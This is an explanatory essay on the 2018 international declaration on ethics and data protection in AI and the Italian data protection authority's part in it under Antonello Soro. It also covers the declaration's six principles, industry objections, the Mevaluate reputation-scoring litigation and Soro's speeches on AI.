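# Antonello Soro, the Italian data protection authority and the 2018 declaration on ethics and data protection in AI

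## What was the 2018 declaration, and what was Italy's part in writing it?

The *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a six-page statement by the world's privacy regulators on how people should design and use AI systems. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) adopted it in Brussels on 23 October 2018. In it, the Conference endorsed six guiding principles, called for common international principles of AI governance and set up a permanent working group on the subject. The declaration has no legal force of its own. Its title page lists three authors: the French data protection authority (Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés, CNIL), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which Antonello Soro then chaired.

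A data protection authority is an independent public body that supervises how companies and public offices handle personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It hears complaints, inspects organisations and advises lawmakers. By 2018 the Conference had brought these authorities together every year for four decades, according to the EDPS annual report (2019). Each meeting had a closed session for accredited members and observers, and a public one. The Conference later renamed itself the Global Privacy Assembly.

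Soro was well into his term on the four-member board that runs the Garante when the Conference met in Brussels. The other members in 2018 were Augusta Iannini, Giovanna Bianchi Clerici and Licia Califano, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2018* (2019), the press summary of that year's annual report. The board had a seven-year term, which Razzante's *Gogna mediatica-giudiziaria* (2019) counts from 2012. Soro presented the term's last annual report on 7 May 2019, in the speech *Relazione annuale 2018* (2019). The next board seems to have taken over in about 2020, since its president, Pasquale Stanzione, looked back on a first year of work when he presented the report for 2020.

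### The rules in the background

Much of the declaration's vocabulary comes from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's binding law on personal data, began to apply on 25 May 2018, five months before the Brussels meeting. One of its basic rules is purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to decide why it is collecting data and forbids it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. A clinic that collects a patient's phone number to arrange appointments cannot rely on that purpose to pass the number to an advertiser. The French authority, CNIL, applies the requirement of a purpose to AI systems in *AI*, its guidance for developers. Developers must set a clear and legitimate objective at the design stage, before they train anything.

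Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. This rule is in tension with machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples and usually performs better with more examples.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

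### Two days at the Palais d'Egmont

The closed session took place on 22 and 23 October 2018. The ICDPPC (2018) counted 236 delegates from 76 countries in its closing press release. The EDPS reported 206 delegates in its annual report and 350 accredited members and observers in a press release (EDPS, 2018). The Conference's own count seems the best to use. The figure of 206 may leave out observers, since the EDPS press release lists 205 delegates from data protection authorities separately from 43 observers.

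The programme that the ICDPPC (2018) published in advance scheduled a discussion of the Conference's own future first on Monday, then one on ethics and data protection in AI between lunch and a coffee break. Tuesday was to open with reports from the Conference's working groups, followed by the presentation of draft texts, debate and votes. Monday's single slot on AI left little time for drafting, so the declaration was probably close to final before the meeting began. The ICDPPC's *Closed Session* (2018) lists the six texts that the Conference adopted. Besides the declaration, they concerned e-learning platforms, cooperation with consumer protection authorities, a census of the Conference, its rules of procedure and a roadmap for turning it into a permanent organisation.

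In May 2018 the French authority, the CNIL, announced in *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018) that the Conference had chosen AI as one of its main working subjects and would hold a worldwide discussion of it at the October meeting. The CNIL would have known this because its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, chaired the Executive Committee, which sets the agenda of the closed session. She held that post until the Brussels meeting elected the British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to succeed her.

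### Three authors and fourteen co-sponsors

The declaration lists 17 bodies, three as authors and 14 as co-sponsors. The co-sponsors are the authorities of Argentina, Québec, Norway, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Belgium, Hong Kong, Ireland, Poland, Mexico, Hungary, Germany, Canada and the Philippines. Eight of them are European, and none is from Africa or the United States.

Nearly a hundred authorities took part in the closed session that adopted the text, according to the Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities* (2018). The declaration is therefore the position of the whole Conference, and the 17 names identify only those who wrote the draft or supported it beforehand.

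The Garante was one of the declaration's three authors, a greater formal role than that of co-sponsors such as the Polish and Philippine authorities. The IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, correctly reported that week that the French, European and Italian bodies had co-authored the declaration. The Garante is listed last because the three authors appear in alphabetical order. The credits name only institutions, not Soro or any other commissioner.

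A second Italian, Giovanni Buttarelli, did have a prominent part in the meeting, and readers can easily take him for the head of the Italian authority. A judge by training, he led the EDPS, which supervises how the EU's own institutions and bodies handle personal data. *Garante* is also the ordinary Italian word for such a regulator, and Eunews (2018), interviewing him before the conference, called him the "Garante europeo" and said he had written the foundations of Italian privacy law. In the same interview, Buttarelli spoke of the "Garante italiano" as a separate body with its own tasks. He had won the bid to host the 2018 conference with a project on digital ethics. He led the EDPS until 2019, according to the Italian law book *Etica digitale e Intelligenza Artificiale*, which refers to him as the late Giovanni Buttarelli.

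Buttarelli opened the public session in the European Parliament on 24 October, the day after the vote. His speech, *Choose Humanity* (2018), called the declaration a historic document and pointed out that the closed and public sessions had shared a theme for the first time. He was speaking for the EDPS, an EU body, so the speech is good evidence of what the EDPS wanted from the text but no evidence of what Soro or the Garante wanted.

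### From Marrakesh and Paris

The regulators had first discussed AI together two years earlier, at the Conference's 2016 meeting in Marrakesh. On the first morning of the closed session, they discussed robotics and AI in depth, with outside presenters such as Ian Kerr and Mireille Hildebrandt. The ICDPPC's *Closed session agenda* (2016) lists the topics as the manipulation of trust by social robots, discrimination by AI, the unpredictability of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks), and the duty to explain its results.

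The EDPS (2016) had prepared a background paper for that discussion. It covers big data and profiling, image recognition, language processing, autonomous machines and self-driving cars, with questions for the regulators after each. In the most substantial pages, on machine learning, the EDPS explained that a system learns only from the data its makers feed it, so any bias in the data passes into the predictions. If people then act on those predictions, their actions produce new data that reinforce the bias. The EDPS also doubted that a regulator would gain much by looking inside a finished algorithm. The regulator would have to examine the learning process and the training data, and might even need to build a second model to check whether the first was fair, which would raise the same problem again. On purpose limitation, the EDPS only asked whether software that can read old, unstructured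 documents would weaken the rule.

In his opening speech, Buttarelli called this paper "the trigger" for what the Conference had adopted. He was praising his own office's work, but the declaration partly supports his claim. Its preamble begins with the Marrakesh discussion and then covers biased training data and the opacity of deep learning, both of which the EDPS had raised in 2016. However, the EDPS listed topics and problems in the paper and did not try to draw up a set of principles.

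The clearest source for those is a French report, the CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017). A recent law, the Digital Republic Bill, had given the CNIL the task of leading a national reflection on the ethics of digital technology, and the report came out of a public debate on algorithms and AI that it ran in 2017, with 60 partners, 45 events and about 3,000 participants. The report set out two "founding principles". The first was fairness. An algorithm should be fair to its users as citizens and communities as well as consumers, and its makers should consider its collective effects as well as its effects on each person. The CNIL's example was predictive policing, which can harm whole neighbourhoods. The second principle was "continued attention and vigilance". Everyone involved in an algorithmic system, from designer to user, should keep questioning it in an organised way,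 because many people have a hand in it, its results are often hard to foresee and users tend to trust it too much.

Both ideas are in the ICDPPC's declaration, in the same order, as principles 1 and 2. Principle 1 is based on fairness and includes the duty to consider the impact on groups and on society. Principle 2 opens with the words "continued attention and vigilance", the same phrase used in the CNIL's English text. The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is very unlikely. The declaration also includes several of the CNIL's practical proposals, such as audits, ethics committees, education and public support for research.

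The declaration changed the French ideas in ways that brought them closer to the law the regulators already enforced. The CNIL had wanted fairness to apply to every algorithm, whether or not it handled personal data, and had insisted that the users' interest must prevail, but the declaration leaves out that last demand. The first item under fairness is now a version of purpose limitation, under which an AI system should stay consistent with its original purposes and nobody should use data in a way incompatible with the reason for collecting it. Principle 2 also adds the word "accountability", a standard term in data protection law for an organisation's duty to answer for what it does with data.

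### The Garante's share

Any of the three authors could have made those changes. Purpose limitation and accountability were already established principles of European data protection law, so their presence in the text is no more evidence of Italian drafting than of French or EU drafting. No earlier Italian document has been found that relates to the declaration the way the CNIL's report does.

A search also found no drafting record showing how the authors divided the work. The Garante's own account may well exist, most likely in its full annual report for 2018 or its newsletters of October and November that year, but the search found neither the report nor the newsletters.

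The EDPS's publications reveal little about Italy's part in the declaration. In its annual report, the EDPS traced the declaration back to its own Marrakesh paper and did not mention the Garante in that passage. In *What do we learn from Machine Learning?*, a blog post published after the conference, Buttarelli praised the authorities of Norway, France, the United Kingdom and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein for their published work on AI. He did not mention Italy, but said he was naming "only a few". Neither omission is strong evidence about Italy's role, since a joint text seldom shows what each contributor did and the EDPS was mainly describing its own work.

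The author credit is better evidence that the Garante helped write the declaration. The French authority chaired the Conference and the EDPS hosted it, so both had an obvious reason to lead work on the year's main text, but the Garante had neither role. Hosting did not guarantee a credit, since the Bulgarian authority co-hosted the conference and is not among the 17 names. The Conference also had a separate rank for authorities that only wanted to support the draft. The most natural explanation for the Garante's author credit is that its staff or board worked on the text, though it is not known how much they wrote or which parts.

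Soro presided over the Garante's board when the authority put its name to the declaration, and he presumably approved the decision. No known document connects him with the wording.

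## What do the six principles ask for, and what was objected to?

The six principles fill a little over two of the declaration's six pages. Each is a general sentence followed by three to five examples of how to put it into practice.

The wording gives the principles little force. The ICDPPC wrote that AI systems "shall" respect human rights in general, but used "should" for the principles themselves. The examples follow the words "in particular by" or "including by", so they are illustrations rather than a list of duties. Many begin with a verb of encouragement, such as "promoting", "fostering" or "investing in". People have rights of access, objection and erasure "where applicable", which in practice means where their own law already grants them. A phrase like this was probably unavoidable in a text for regulators from dozens of legal systems. The declaration sets no sanctions or deadlines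 and names nobody to hear complaints. Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. A regulator who wants to enforce a principle from the declaration has to find the same rule in binding law, so it matters which parts restate that law and which go beyond it.

### Who answered the consultation

The Conference asked for public comments only after it had adopted the text. It received 17 submissions by the deadline of 15 February 2019, according to the ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019). Eight came from business, including Google, the insurers Aviva and AIG, the European Banking Federation and the technology associations Digital Europe and Bitkom. Eight Latin American NGOs sent one joint submission. The rest came from a think tank, the Bavarian data protection commissioner, a Danish government agency and a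 few individuals and others. None came from the Asia-Pacific region. The Hong Kong authority, which summarised the replies, advised readers to bear the predominance of business in mind.

The think tank was the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. According to a notice on Mondaq, it sent comments on 25 January 2019 asking for changes to all six principles. Companies made many of the same arguments, so the commercial side was somewhat stronger than eight out of 17 suggests. All the respondents said they broadly supported the principles, and their objections concerned scope and wording.

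### A platform for rating reputations

The Garante had already ruled on a system that illustrates the principles. In June 2015 Mevaluate, a group of two companies and a non-profit association, told the authority that it planned a web platform for rating people's reputations. Members would upload documents about themselves or others, such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates, court judgments, diplomas and awards for bravery. "Reputational consultants" would check that the documents were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a score. Companies could then look up a job applicant, supplier or customer. A member could also create a "profile against" another person, even one who had never joined.

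The score had five parts: criminal, tax, civil, work and civic engagement, and education. *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes a scale from A-A-A-100-100 for the best possible person to Z-Z-Z-0-0 for the worst.

On 24 November 2016 the board of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali banned Mevaluate from processing individuals' data in the way it had proposed. Soro signed the decision, *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), twice, as president and as rapporteur, the member who presents a case to the others. The board's main ground was that a reputation is so closely tied to a person's dignity that a private company should not measure it without a law setting the requirements and limits. The board also found fault with the consent and with the amount, quality and security of the data.

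The decision came almost two years before the declaration and applied Italy's earlier Privacy Code, so the comparison with the six principles is only an illustration. It is also debatable whether the platform was AI. Galli points out that it seems to follow fixed rules and not learn from data, and he thinks the label is exaggerated. However, De Paoli (2019), in *Intelligenza artificiale, etica, governance e politica pubblica*, listed it among the Garante's relevant cases when he presented the authority's view of AI. The declaration does not settle the question because it does not define AI. The ICDPPC reported that a participant at a meeting with NGOs in Tunis in June 2019 asked the regulators for a definition.

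### Principle 1: fairness

The first principle is that people should design, develop and use AI with respect for human rights and fairness. It goes further than the GDPR, which regulates data and not software, by applying purpose limitation to AI systems as well. Two other items go beyond existing law. Developers should consider the effects of AI on groups and on society, whereas the GDPR mainly protects individuals. The Conference also recognised a need for "boundaries on certain uses", but did not name any use it would rule out.

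Mevaluate's platform would have used existing documents for a new purpose, such as grading a party to a dispute from the court judgment that settled it. The Garante objected to this for people who had not joined the platform. It wrote that even if the documents were public, the platform would use them to produce new assessments quite distinct from the original information, and would need free consent or another legal basis to do so.

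The Garante also feared that the platform would encourage people to inform on one another, because members were to earn royalties according to how often others viewed the profiles they had created. It mentioned this danger only in passing and said it would not examine the payment scheme. Principle 1 would have given it a reason to consider the scheme's effect on society.

CIPL objected to the rule on reuse because AI needs large amounts of data from many sources, and people may find beneficial uses for data that nobody foresaw. It wanted a broader reading of "reasonable expectations" that also took account of benefits and risks, and it proposed allowing any use that does not undermine or conflict with the original purpose. This objection is weak because the declaration only rules out uses that are incompatible with the original purpose, which already leaves room for related ones. CIPL's test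 would allow far more, since a new use rarely undermines the old one. For example, it would let a clinic sell its patients' phone numbers, because the clinic could still use them to arrange appointments.

Bitkom, which represents the German digital industry, objected to the item on groups, arguing that effects on groups and society are ambiguous and hard to assess, and that data protection authorities should not be the ones to assess them. The Latin American NGOs in effect replied with an example from their region, where, they wrote, AI systems with biased databases identify the parts of a city where crimes are most likely. Everyone who lives there bears the consequences, whether or not the system holds any data about them. Bitkom was right that the authorities lack a method and, in many countries, a clear mandate. But the example shows that the effects can be concrete enough to examine,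 and principle 1 only requires people to take them into consideration. The preamble also says that the authorities should work with other bodies responsible for human rights.

### Principle 2: vigilance and accountability

Under the second principle, everyone responsible for an AI system should keep watching its effects and answer for them, through measures such as audits, continuous monitoring and impact assessments. Much of this is already law in Europe, where the GDPR requires accountability and, before high-risk processing, an impact assessment. The Conference went further by spreading responsibility over "the whole chain of actors", including designers. A company that only writes the software may have no duties under the GDPR, which imposes them on those who process personal data. The Conference also added independent ethics committees and periodic reviews of the oversight arrangements.

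Bitkom asked who would nominate these committees and which countries would take part. The declaration doesn't specify either, and Mevaluate's experience suggests that Bitkom was right to ask. Mevaluate's holding company had set up a "World Ethics Committee" to check the values behind the scores. Galli found a document in which the committee approved the criteria for Italy and said that it should reassess them within two years, but he found no later assessment and no sign of further activity. A company that appoints its own committee can satisfy the wording about "demonstrable governance processes" without much independent scrutiny. The Latin American NGOs wanted stricter oversight of public institutions, with independent authorities or committees auditing their AI systems.

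Digital Europe and AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, objected that principle 2 treats all AI systems alike. They wanted the level of oversight to depend on the level of risk. The objection is sound, because a program that sorts holiday photos needs less vigilance than one that grades job applicants, and principle 2 does not distinguish between them. EU legislators later took a similar approach in the AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier systems.

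AIG also noted that the principles do not directly address the risk that people will leave their decisions to the machine. The Garante had raised this risk in 2016, when it doubted whether anyone should entrust a judgement as delicate as one about a person's reputation to an automated system.

### Principle 3: transparency and intelligibility

The third principle concerns what people can learn about an AI system. The Conference called for research on explainable AI, systems that outsiders can audit, and information suited to each audience. In part this restates the GDPR, which already requires organisations to tell people why they process personal data and, for solely automated decisions, to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The Conference also said that people should always know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, which the GDPR does not generally require.

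Most of the business respondents commented on this principle. Google argued that only experts could read published source code, and that publishing it would not necessarily make a system clearer but would invite misuse and threaten intellectual property. Digital Europe and Bitkom also doubted that disclosing an algorithm was a useful way to explain it. CIPL said that nobody can explain why certain complex algorithms reach a particular result, and suggested also offering human review and ways to seek redress.

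These are fair points about source code, but the declaration does not call for its publication. It mentions "algorithmic transparency" together with auditability and adds that the information must be meaningful, which is close to what Google and Digital Europe wanted. An auditor can also inspect a system in confidence. The Latin American NGOs had the more serious complaint that it was unfair to expect individuals to inform themselves about such complex systems. They wanted organisations to respect people's rights with or without their consent to data processing.

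In the Mevaluate case, the Italian courts spent five years on the question of how much a company must explain. The Garante had found that the group could not show that its algorithm worked. The Tribunale di Roma (2018), which first heard Mevaluate's challenge, thought the market would judge whether it worked. On 4 April 2018, it held that private bodies need no special law to run a rating scheme and that members accept the algorithm when they join. It annulled the Garante's ban, except for profiles against non-members, who had not consented.

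The Garante appealed to Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), which overturned the judgment on 25 May 2021 and sent the case back to Rome. The court held that consent is valid only if people know what they are agreeing to, and that they cannot know this if the algorithm's *schema esecutivo*, roughly the procedure it follows, is hidden from them. The Rome court then ruled for the Garante on 22 June 2022, as Galli recounts. Mevaluate had explained which facts counted more than others, but not how the algorithm arrived at a score.

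Mevaluate appealed in turn and won on 6 October 2023. This time the Cassazione held that a company may describe its algorithm in ordinary language, as long as the description is detailed and unambiguous. Users do not have to see or understand the mathematics. The judges also rejected the Rome court's demand for the "specific weight" of each factor, saying that this was a scientific term about weight and volume, according to QuotidianoPiù (2023).

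Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, writes that the Cassazione decided the merits and annulled the Garante's ban, and Galli also describes the ruling as final. QuotidianoPiù reported that the case would return to a lower court again, but the two legal scholars are more likely to be right than a short news item. The ban on profiles against non-members may still stand, since the dispute after 2018 was about members' consent.

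Galli thinks the Cassazione set a sensible test and then misapplied it. Mevaluate's rules gave recent facts more weight than old ones but didn't specify whether the algorithm measured time in days, months or years. They weighted each unpaid debt or other civil default by its "gravity" without defining the word. A prospective member could not have worked out even roughly how a given fact would affect the score. The criticism is convincing, because a description with such gaps is hard to call detailed and unambiguous.

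The business has continued under another name, with an association called Crop News now running the platform and Mevaluate still producing the ratings. In about 2022 the Garante asked Crop News to explain a project for rating secondary school students, according to Cerrina Feroni's *Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*.

### Principle 4: ethics by design

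The fourth principle is closest to existing law. Developers should build privacy into a system from the start and make protective settings the default, as the GDPR already requires of organisations that process personal data. The principle adds that developers should assess the expected effects on society as well as on individuals, repeat the assessment at relevant points in the system's life, and set out what ethical and fair use requires in each case.

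Mevaluate's design would have failed on the older, legal part alone. Italy's Privacy Code already required data minimisation, and the Garante found that the platform would collect documents in bulk and make them all available to its users. The main protection was a user name and password. The platform would encrypt judicial data but not other sensitive documents, and it would update its antivirus software only every six months. It would also keep profiles against third parties for a year after a member had left, and Mevaluate gave no reason for this.

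CIPL wanted this principle to mention risk and to weigh the benefits of AI against possible harm. The declaration already says that protective measures should be "proportional to the type of system", so the first half of the request adds little. The second half is more doubtful, since the people who benefit from a system are often not the ones who bear the risk. An employer may benefit from a reputation score, for instance, while its errors harm the applicant who is rejected. The Bavarian commissioner made the more useful suggestion of using impact assessments to examine what happens when someone combines several sets of data. For example, each of Mevaluate's documents might be harmless by itself, but together they would make up a file on a person's whole life.

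### Principle 5: empowerment of individuals

Most of the fifth principle lists rights from data protection law, including access, objection, erasure and the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Conference added that where the law does not provide this last right, people should at least be able to challenge the decision. It also added a right to object to or appeal against "technologies that influence personal development or opinions". In the GDPR, the right to object mainly covers direct marketing and processing that an organisation justifies by a public task or its own legitimate interests. The declaration's wording could cover a news feed or a video recommendation system regardless of the legal basis, but the text does not say to whom a person would object or what would have to happen next.

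The Mevaluate case shows why a right to challenge matters. Members could add documents to their profiles, but the Garante noted that they would have no way to contest the algorithm's assessment. Mevaluate also wanted its members to insert a clause into their contracts with workers, contractors and customers, requiring them to let documents about them be published. Anyone who refused could lose the contract. The Garante held that consent given under such a threat is not free. The Tribunale di Roma disagreed, mainly because the clause was optional and separate from membership, though it conceded that the clause might be unlawful for ordinary employees. The Cassazione left the question open in both of its rulings.

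The European Banking Federation objected that the principle repeats an ambiguity in Article 22 of the GDPR. A "right not to be subject to" an automated decision could mean that such decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies, or only that a person may ask for a human to decide instead. The Federation proposed allowing automated decisions, with a right to request human review of significant ones.

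The ambiguity did exist in 2019, and the declaration did not resolve it. But the proposed remedy would have weakened the protection, since people often do not know that a machine has assessed them and so would not ask for a review. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken the stricter view. In a credit-scoring case decided on 7 December 2023, it read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and held that a score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale* (Brutti, 2024) considers this ruling in its discussion of the Mevaluate case. The same reasoning could apply to a reputation score if an employer relied on it to reject an applicant.

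A Danish respondent who signed as "Observer" wrote that once an authority or company has introduced an automated system, people stop challenging its decisions. Legal wording cannot solve this practical problem. The respondent suggested having a person reconsider every contested decision without using any algorithm.

### Principle 6: reduction of unlawful bias

The last principle is that people should reduce and mitigate "unlawful biases or discriminations" that result from the use of data in AI. In one respect this is weaker than the law, which prohibits unlawful discrimination. The principle's first example, respect for international instruments on human rights and non-discrimination, partly makes up for this. The requirement that data be accurate and up to date comes from data protection law. The Conference also listed research into technical ways of finding and correcting bias, and specific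 guidance on the subject.

It also asked that data be "as complete as possible", which is in tension with data minimisation. CIPL and AmCham EU used this principle to argue that developers need larger data sets to reduce discrimination. The European Banking Federation thought the wording on accuracy was too weak. It had some reason to, since the text requires only "reasonable steps" and wrong data can do as much damage as biased data.

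Accuracy was also the Garante's concern in the Mevaluate case. It pointed out that consultants might fail to spot a forged document, and that nobody had shown that volunteers or people with awards for bravery are more reliable in business than anyone else. It did not ask whether the score would favour some groups over others, although it could have. People with little money or free time have fewer diplomas and less volunteering to upload, so an algorithm that counts such documents could give them lower scores even if every document were genuine.

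## What did Soro say in public about AI, and does it match the declaration?

A search found no public statement by Soro that names the declaration. Four of his speeches between July 2018 and June 2020 deal with AI, and none mentions it, though three came after the Brussels vote. Garante Privacy also left it out of the press summary of its work in 2018, although the summary's section on international activity covers the Council of Europe's AI guidelines and the OECD. An interview or press release from autumn 2018, or the book Soro published a year later, may still mention it.

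The omission is most noticeable in Soro's speech for European Data Protection Day, *Giornata europea della protezione dei dati personali 2019* (Soro, 2019). He noted that the international governance of technology had just come up at Davos, where there was strong interest in common rules but difficulty in finding a shared structure. Three months earlier, his own authority had co-written the declaration, which called for common international principles on AI. He credited "the European institutions" with a recent commitment to ethical AI but did not mention the declaration. The speech would have been an obvious place to do so if he had considered it a major achievement.

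### July 2018: opinions in mathematical form

Soro had set out his views on AI before the Brussels meeting. On 10 July 2018, a few weeks after the GDPR began to apply, he told an audience that included the president of the Chamber of Deputies that algorithms are not neutral (Soro, 2018, *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità*). He called them human opinions "structured in mathematical form" and said they reflect their designers' preconceptions and can turn algorithmic discrimination into social discrimination. Blitz Quotidiano's *Soro, Garante della Privacy* took its headline from this passage.

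The description fits a program with handwritten rules better than machine learning, where bias often comes from the training examples and the designer may never state a rule. But Soro also discussed the data, warning that if developers give a diagnostic program wrongly classified cases, it will make wrong diagnoses and patients may die.

Soro left two harder questions open. He asked whether a machine that makes unforeseeable choices of its own could become legally responsible for them, and whether an algorithm may decide which patients deserve treatment and which do not because their prognosis is poor.

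Soro turned to the GDPR for a remedy. He said it lets people contest automated decisions, makes the logic transparent and requires a human "filter", at least as a last resort. This reading was generous, because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects. A doctor's decision to refuse treatment after considering a program's advice may well fall outside it.

In the speech, Soro also discussed a project the Lombardy region was considering, which would reuse patients' health data for research. The Garante wanted a clearer division of roles between the public bodies and the companies involved. Soro added that AI experiments on a large part of the population need a careful data protection impact assessment. He was less worried about machines taking people's jobs than about the "robotisation" of the workers themselves. His example was delivery riders, who take orders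 from an algorithm and have no human boss to whom they can assert their rights.

### January 2019: Estonia, Singapore and China

By the following January, Soro's main concern was the state. He began by claiming that AI's ability to learn by itself tends to push people to the margins of decision-making "in many circumstances". He did not say which ones, and most of his evidence concerned surveillance.

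Soro compared three countries that had adopted digital technology quickly. Estonia had electronic voting and recognised internet access as a fundamental right, but had also significantly limited privacy. Singapore was testing postal drones and self-driving taxis while the authorities monitored social media posts with sentiment analysis, software that estimates the mood or opinion in a text. China went furthest. Soro described facial recognition in companies and public places, a public screen that displayed the identities of suspects and debtors, and helmets with sensors meant to detect workers' emotional state. Above all, he described a social credit score for citizens, which seemed to him to point the way to a new "digital totalitarianism".

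He presented surveillance as a problem for democracies as well as China. Democracies had also restricted rights in response to terrorism, he said, and in Europe the courts had largely been the ones to contain this. He said Europe's task was to redraw the limits of what is technically possible according to what is legally and ethically acceptable. The idea goes back to Stefano Rodotà, the Garante's first president. In *Relazione 2016*, Soro had already quoted Rodotà's question of whether everything technically possible is also ethically, socially and legally acceptable.

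### May 2019: embryos, courts and weapons

Soro's speech of 7 May 2019, *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona* (Soro, 2019), has the widest range of examples. He said that some countries were moving towards "predictive" justice, in which algorithms help decide guilt, liberty and punishment. He feared the reckless military use of machine learning, including mobile robots that can imitate human perception and decision-making, while international law was uncertain. He also mentioned algorithms that assess which embryo is fit to implant and how likely a hospital patient is to survive.

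He warned that if such systems are not free of prejudice about gender, ethnicity or class, they could reproduce "in geometric progression" the discrimination they were supposed to free people from. He gave no figures, and the phrase is best read as rhetoric, but bias can compound, as the EDPS had explained in 2016.

Soro's main argument for keeping people involved was that machines cannot replace human judgement, though he conceded that they can reduce errors and the misuse of discretion. He tied this to the guarantees of participation, transparency and access through which democracy works. This argument is more durable than a claim that machines are inaccurate, because a program could predict reoffending better than any judge and still give the defendant no hearing. Its practical weakness is that a tired official who approves whatever the program recommends does not give the defendant a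 hearing either. Soro called for human intervention but did not explain how to make it more than a formality.

### The book and facial recognition

*Democrazia e potere dei dati* (Soro, 2019), a 190-page book published that October, brought these themes together. Federica Resta collaborated on it, and Giuliano Amato wrote the preface. The book evidently draws on the speeches, since its line about people's careless surrender of the "fragments of freedom" that are their data also occurs in the January speech. Fabozzi (2019) quotes the line in *La pigrizia dei sorvegliati*, a review for the newspaper *il manifesto*.

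According to Fabozzi, Soro's answer to this surrender is to build safeguards into the technology at the design stage. Fabozzi objects that this could give the platforms even more power, because they do the designing. He compares it with asking social networks to separate fake news from truth. He also recalls a Facebook programme in Australia that invited users to send in nude photos of themselves so that its software could recognise and block copies. The risk is real where nobody outside the company checks the design, but smaller where a regulator can inspect the system, so the declaration's call for audits would help.

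Soro was still in office in June 2020 because a government crisis and then the pandemic had delayed the choice of a new board. Soro (2020), in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, said that the authority had welcomed a European proposal for a moratorium on facial recognition. He did not want to rule the technology out everywhere, because in some fields, with limits and safeguards, it could achieve what other methods hardly could. He worried that using it routinely for convenience could lead people down a "slippery slope" until they accepted a gradual loss of freedom without question. If the police were to use it, he wanted a national law with uniform limits, since some local authorities had begun to act on their own.

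This is the closest he came to specifying the "boundaries on certain uses" in principle 1, though nothing in the speech suggests he had the declaration in mind.

### Where the speeches and the declaration agree

Soro and the Conference agreed that AI systems should be transparent, that people should be able to contest a machine's decision and that bias is a serious danger. Soro had made all three points in his July 2018 speech, before the vote. He openly took the first two from the GDPR, which the French authority and the EDPS knew just as well. He could therefore readily have endorsed the text, but the shared views are not evidence that he shaped it.

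One similarity in wording is more suggestive, but it is weak evidence that Soro influenced the declaration. In July he called for the protection of human dignity "by design", and in October the ICDPPC adopted "ethics by design" as the main idea of principle 4. "Privacy by design" was already a standard phrase among regulators, and anyone in the field could have adapted it. Buttarelli had also built the whole conference around digital ethics.

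Soro and the ICDPPC were both concerned about market concentration, but they proposed different remedies. The ICDPPC mentioned the trend towards concentration in AI once, in the declaration's preamble, and later proposed working with competition regulators. None of the declaration's six principles deals with it. Soro discussed it at length and proposed making fuller use of the GDPR's right to data portability, which allows people to take their data from one service to another. He argued that this right, combined with systems that can work together, would make it easier to leave a dominant platform. In May 2019 he added that competition authorities might treat the unlawful pooling of data sets as an abuse of a dominant position.

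Soro also spoke about sovereignty and war, which the declaration does not discuss. In May 2019 he argued that sovereignty used to rest on the exclusive legitimate use of force and now rests on computing power, which must therefore answer to democratic institutions. The declaration was unlikely to cover these subjects because it was written for regulators from dozens of countries, and defence is outside the remit of most data protection authorities.

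The declaration does not mention China either. Its preamble cites a concern among "many stakeholders" that AI combined with mass surveillance could curtail fundamental rights, but names no country. A more pointed passage would probably have been hard to agree on because the Hong Kong authority was one of the co-sponsors.

The declaration includes independent ethics committees, collaborative standards and governance involving many parties, none of which has a real counterpart in Soro's speeches. Audits are a less clear case. Soro did not call for audits of AI systems in general, but he wanted an impact assessment for large AI experiments in health care and described the Garante's inspections at length.

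The larger difference is over who should do the checking. The Conference wanted to share the task among companies, trusted third parties, ethics committees and public authorities, while Soro relied mainly on parliaments, courts and regulators. In 2020 he accepted that platforms should take more responsibility, but insisted that the final decision on fundamental rights belongs to a public authority. One would expect the head of a regulator to tell parliament this, so it may reflect the occasion as much as a disagreement with the declaration.

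### Law first, or ethics as well?

In a May 2019 speech, Soro said that Europe aims to combine innovation with dignity through its ethics code for AI and "above all" through the founding principles of data protection law. The code he meant was probably the ethics guidelines that an expert group had drawn up for the EU. Those guidelines formed the background to the European Commission's policy paper on human-centred AI, *Creare fiducia nell'intelligenza artificiale antropocentrica* (2019), dated 8 April.

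This clause is limited evidence of Soro's own view, because he was describing Europe's aim and did not argue for the ranking. Elsewhere he usually named ethics and law together, and in the speech on the Garante's work in 2016 he had spoken of ethical admissibility "even before" legal admissibility.

The end of the May speech is better evidence of his priorities. He said that the rules now defined the right to data protection as completely as possible, and that the challenge for the next board was to make it effective. Similarly, civil society participants told the regulators in Tunis the following month that they wanted the authorities to enforce existing law first. But Soro was not consistent about how to make the right effective. In July 2018 he refused to suspend fines while organisations adjusted to the GDPR, although he promised to apply them gradually. By June 2020 he was saying that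 data protection must ultimately depend on public awareness, not on deterrence or sanctions.

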